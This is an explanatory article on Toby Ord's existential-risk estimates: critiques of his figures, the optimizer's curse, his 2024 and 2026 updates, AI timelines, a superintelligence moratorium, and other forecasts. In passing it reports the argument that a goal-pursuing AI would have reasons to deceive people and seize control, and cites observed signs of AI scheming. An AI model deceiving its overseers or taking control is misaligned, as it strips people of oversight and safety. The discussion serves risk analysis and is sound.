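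Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which they can't learn from a single probability. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Ord's two totals, 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 overall, partly address this, but he did not give Wiblin and colleagues a similar pair for AI alone.

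The four reviewers of chapter 6 disagreed about whether unreliable numbers are better than none. They suggested spending more on resilience, such as emergency food supplies and the preservation of knowledge, which would help after many kinds of disaster, including ones nobody has foreseen. This approach needs fewer estimates, but it still needs some, because stored food would do a lot for the survivors of a nuclear winter and very little against an AI that had taken control.

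### The table as a ranking

A more modest way to use the table is to keep the order of the risks and ignore the values. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* suggests this, and distinguishes calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time) from discrimination (whether likelier events get higher numbers). Nobody can check Ord's calibration without observing many catastrophes, so the article treats his figures as relative ranks. It also suggests that "1 in 6" has the right psychological impact, since people might ignore 1 in 100 and panic at 1 in 3, but Ord did not give that as his reason for publishing 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 3.

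A ranking leaves out most of what Ord wanted to communicate. The order would be the same if every figure were a thousand times smaller, and ranks can't be added up to give a total risk. The order is also somewhat uncertain. If the risk from AI is a third of Ord's estimate and the risk from engineered pandemics is three times his estimate, pandemics rank first, at 10% against 3.3%. AI would still rank above nuclear war even if the risk from nuclear war were also three times his estimate, at 3.3% against 0.3%, provided the errors are no larger than a factor of 3.

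### The optimizer's curse

Rankings of uncertain estimates are also subject to the optimizer's curse, which means that the item at the top is usually an overestimate. Suppose one danger has a true risk of 1% and another has a true risk of 0.25%. If someone estimates the first at 1.1% and the second at 2%, the second tops the list because its risk was overestimated eightfold. Underestimates don't balance this out, because a badly underestimated danger rarely reaches the top.

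In June 2026 titotal simulated how large this effect might be for existential risks. The program draws 100 threats whose true risks start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law with exponent 2, which means the chance that a threat exceeds a given level of risk falls tenfold when the level rises tenfold. It estimates each risk by multiplying the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. It then compares the highest estimate with the true risk of that threat.

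Over thousands of runs, the median run overestimated the top threat by a factor of more than 50,000. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, when its true risk was 0.00002%. With ten threats instead of a hundred, the median overestimate was a factor of about 1,000. Ord's table has only eleven rows, but titotal argues that the threats researchers considered and dismissed should count too, because a different error could have put one of them on the list.

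If Ord's AI estimate were 50,000 times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 500,000. However, titotal's assumptions almost guarantee a result like this. Under that power law, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk of 10% or more is about 1 in 10,000. Any estimate of 10% is therefore almost certainly a mistake before anyone looks at the reasons for it. One commenter made this objection, noting that the true risks mostly fell within two orders of magnitude while the errors covered about eight.

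titotal responded with a rerun that used an exponent of 1.5, which makes large risks more common, and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overestimate was still more than 100. If the minimum risk stayed the same, the chance that at least one threat has a true risk of 10% or more rises to about 1 in 10, so these settings are much fairer to Ord. Dividing his AI estimate by 100 gives 0.1%, the same as his estimate for nuclear war.

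The curse can also change how the threats rank. In another version, titotal gave half the threats errors of one order of magnitude and the other half errors of two. Typically, the top threat from the more uncertain group looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat from the other group, when it was about a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal argues that if Ord is much less certain about AI, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger. But this again depends on the assumption that large true risks are very rare.

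Another commenter objected that the simulation leaves out everything people learn after the first ranking. Researchers from very different backgrounds have since come to worry about AI, and they can point to evidence such as its growing ability in cyberattacks and signs of scheming. titotal suspects that many of them picked up the same early mistake from one another, and notes that forecasters in a months-long tournament rarely changed their minds even when the organisers paid them to persuade each other. A mistake can spread as people share opinions, but new observations of what AI systems do can show whether an early estimate was too high.

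How much to lower a surprising estimate depends on what the estimator believed before seeing the evidence. If Ord started from a sensible belief and moved only as far as the evidence justified, his 10% estimate already includes the correction. titotal doubts that anyone's informal caution is enough to make that correction. In the original simulation, a typical threat has a true risk of about 1 in 5 million, and moving from there to 10% would take extraordinary evidence.

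Ord starts with a much higher probability. He told Wiblin and colleagues that starting with a tiny one and demanding proof before raising it may help scientists avoid false positives, but isn't how a rational person forms beliefs. titotal warns against starting too high, using the example of an imaginary man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. To avoid seeming overconfident, the man gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, when the scientific figure is about 0.007%.

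Koehler raised a similar worry, that Ord's approach might lead people to fear whatever they understand least. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone is not enough reason for concern. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without two arguments: that intelligence is what gave humans their power over other species, and that an AI pursuing a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control. Those arguments justify starting well above 1 in 5 million, but they don't determine whether to start at 1% or 50%. Ord accepts that there is too little evidence to bring people with different starting points to the same figure.

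## Ord's later statements and how other forecasts compare

### The Precipice Revisited

Ord returned to his estimates in February 2024, in a talk called *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

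Rounding that coarse can hide a lot. The AI risk could have doubled or halved since 2020 without changing the table.

Much of the existential risk from climate change comes from extreme warming, which two developments had made less likely. Emissions were heading for a level between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, far below the one behind many of the direst predictions. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, had also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord noted that human effort had reduced the danger from high emissions, whereas the danger from high sensitivity to carbon dioxide had turned out to be smaller than scientists feared. A reader objected that the IPCC now also expected serious harm at lower temperatures than before. Ord agreed and said "mixed" might be a better summary for climate too.

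The developments Ord cites on nuclear war affect both factors he multiplied in 2020, a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought the nuclear powers closer to fighting. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and Ord thought stockpiles would probably grow after decades of decline. His low second factor depended partly on arsenals staying near their current size. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had also left the field. If these changes doubled both factors, the risk from nuclear war would quadruple from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250, but this would add only 0.3 percentage points to the sum of the risks in Ord's table.

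COVID-19 gave Ord reasons for both hope and alarm about future pandemics. Several vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two years. He was also excited about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing that can detect an unknown germ in waste water, since both work against engineered diseases as well as natural ones. But countries united against the virus for only a few months before politics divided them, and Britain and the United States then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Research on making viruses more dangerous continued much as before, although investigators were about evenly split on whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory. Ord added that language models could help more people learn to make a biological weapon.

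### The reasons on AI, nearly three years later

When Ord wrote the book, the leading work towards general AI used game-playing systems that learned to outmanoeuvre an opponent, and he focused on the danger of an agent like that turning against humanity. By 2024 the most advanced systems were language models. Ord pointed out that these were not inherently agents, so his original scenario did not directly apply. He also noted that they had been trained on so much human writing that the problem had shifted from teaching them about human values to making them care. He expected people to build agents out of them, but hoped that developers might make a safe non-agent system first, or that governments might ban advanced agents.

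Developers went ahead with agents, and in late 2026 the leading models work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Most of the comfort Ord took from this point has gone. The models do still mostly reason in English that people can read, which is an unexpected advantage. In July 2026, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compared this to "manna from heaven" and said that developers should agree not to give it up.

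Ord also suggested in 2024 that language models might level off near human ability, because they learn from text that humans wrote. They have not leveled off in mathematics. Developers went on to train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, a method that doesn't depend on copying human text. By July 2026 an AI had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ord was impressed, but noted that AI systems had not shown they could invent new branches of mathematics. Models may still level off near human ability at work that is hard to check. Ord gave the example of running a café, where an AI learning by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

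Ord thought in 2024 that racing had made the risk worse because it had spread from a few research labs to some of the largest companies on Earth. That concern has grown now that companies use AI to help build the next AI systems. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if this speeds up progress enough, a lab one year ahead could end up about five years ahead, measured at the old pace. The prospect of such a lead encourages everyone to race.

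Better governance was the most hopeful of his reasons, but it has held up less well. In late 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI safety, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a British summit, and the United States and Britain launched AI safety institutes. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and by that summer both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. An executive order of June 2026 partly reversed this retreat by calling for a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the strongest models before release.

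These reasons look worse overall than they did in 2024, but Ord also thinks that AI's gradual improvement, with humans still involved, is somewhat safer than the sudden, fully automated takeoff that people worried about 15 years ago.

### A median date of 2038 and no new risk figure

The clearest change in Ord's views is about timing. *Broad timelines*, published in March 2026, forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. By this he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is at least doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, about twelve years away, whereas in 2020 he gave even odds to something similar, superhuman AI, within a century. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

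Ord argues that nobody should hold a much narrower forecast, because well-informed people still disagree, and when two experts differ, either is equally likely to have the more accurate view. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting advanced AI very soon, gave an 80% interval that began in 2027 and ended after 2050.

Ord has several reasons for thinking advanced AI could take longer to arrive than many people in the field expect. AI research may need breakthroughs that AI cannot yet supply, computing power will probably grow more slowly after about 2030, and humanity might choose to wait. He had already argued in a 2025 interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power.

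In July 2026 Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI systems that far surpass humans at every kind of thinking. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause ends by default when its time runs out, while a moratorium stays in place until people decide to lift it. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless at least half the people on Earth want it. He also expects the United States and China to see a ban as in their own interests once the danger becomes obvious, though they would need a way to check on each other. He suggested that each country could bring a million AI chips to Geneva, test the other's chips and then destroy them all.

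Ord does not appear to have published a new estimate of existential risk since 2020. In the July interview he mentioned a 1-in-100 risk of human extinction from AI, but only as an illustration. He said that even this risk would mean 80 million deaths in expectation, more than died in the Second World War.

### What the new dates would do to the 10%

Ord built his AI estimate in 2020 from a 50% chance that superhuman AI would arrive within a century and a 20% chance of losing control if it did. He has not redone that calculation in public, but his 2026 interval implies about a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives within a hundred years. If the second factor is still 20%, the risk becomes

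0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

or 18%. With his other rows unchanged, the total rises from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 4. To keep the AI risk at 10%, the second factor has to fall to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. So if Ord still believes both his old total for AI and his new dates, he must have become almost twice as optimistic about what happens after such AI arrives.

Ord might have. A model trained on most of what humanity has written is easier to teach about human values than the systems he had in mind in 2020, but an earlier arrival of advanced AI leaves less time to prepare. The 18% figure would still round to 1 in 10 under the coarse rounding he described in 2024, so he could accept it and leave his table unchanged.

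The two definitions don't quite match, so the calculation is rough. In 2020 the first factor was the chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity. The 2026 forecast requires AI that could take over the world and has already greatly sped up science. If the 2026 definition is harder to meet, the chance of meeting the 2020 definition within a century is above 90%, but the chance of disaster after AI meets the 2026 definition may also be above 20%.

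The forecast is also about when such AI will exist, not when people could first build it. Ord insists on this distinction, so his 90% already allows for a moratorium. Someone sure that no moratorium would happen would need a higher first factor, and probably a higher second factor too, because a world that had agreed to wait would presumably be more careful.

### Other forecasts

Other people's estimates differ in what they count as well as in how worried the forecasters are.

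| Date | Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| 2020 | Ben Garfinkel | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 0.1% to 1% |
| 2021, revised 2022 | Joe Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, then above 10% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in a tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
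| 2022 | AI experts in the same tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 2023 | AI researchers in a survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| February 2026 | 59 people at a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% (median), 34% (mean) |

All but the last row are now history, since the forecasters made those estimates before most of the recent progress in AI.

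Garfinkel, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Ord, studied the classic arguments about AI, found them weaker than he had thought, and lowered his estimate by an order of magnitude. Carlsmith, a philosopher, multiplied six probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would be feasible by 2070, and got about 5%. Assuming that such AI would be feasible, his result was about 8%, less than half of Ord's 20% for a similar question. A year later he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, which is higher than Ord's even though it covers a period half as long.

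The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. Its AI question covered only extinction, so a figure below Ord's doesn't necessarily mean less concern. The middle 90% of individual AI forecasts ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

The superforecasters also underestimated the speed of AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who expected AI to remain weak for decades had less reason to fear it this century, so the low estimates of AI risk probably need revising upwards, although a forecaster can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about the danger.

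The summit survey asked about every cause of catastrophe, so its 25% should be compared with Ord's 1 in 6 for total risk rather than his 1 in 10 for AI. Its wording may have raised the answers. Several respondents pointed out that humans could permanently lose power without losing everything they value, and one put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people chose 70% or more.

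### How much agreement is worth

The summit survey of 59 experts is weak evidence that Ord was right, or even too optimistic, since most people go to a summit on existential risk because they already think the risk is high. If a thousand people studied the question and only those who settled on 10% or more chose to work on it, a survey of that field would find a median of at least 10% whatever the true risk was.

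The respondents also learn from each other. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, and had given them influential memos to read before polling them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. But the respondents had still spent years reading the same books, including Ord's. Ord wrote in *Broad timelines* that many people working on the biggest risks have told him *The Precipice* inspired them. When respondents give a figure close to his, some of that agreement comes from the influence of his own estimate.

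Shared errors make a large sample much less informative. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 59 estimates is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones, because 59 ÷ (1 + 58 × 0.5) ≈ 2. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even at 0.1 the 59 estimates would be equivalent to fewer than nine independent ones.

Garfinkel's disagreement is more informative than most of the agreement, because he knew the same arguments and worked with people who accepted them. The 2023 survey is probably the best check on Ord's figure. Its organisers approached researchers who had published at leading AI venues, whether or not they worried about AI, and one version of the question used almost the same event and period as Ord's. The median answer to that version was half Ord's figure, but the result depends on the wording. Other researchers, asked about catastrophe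 caused specifically by humans failing to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though that event is narrower and should be less likely.
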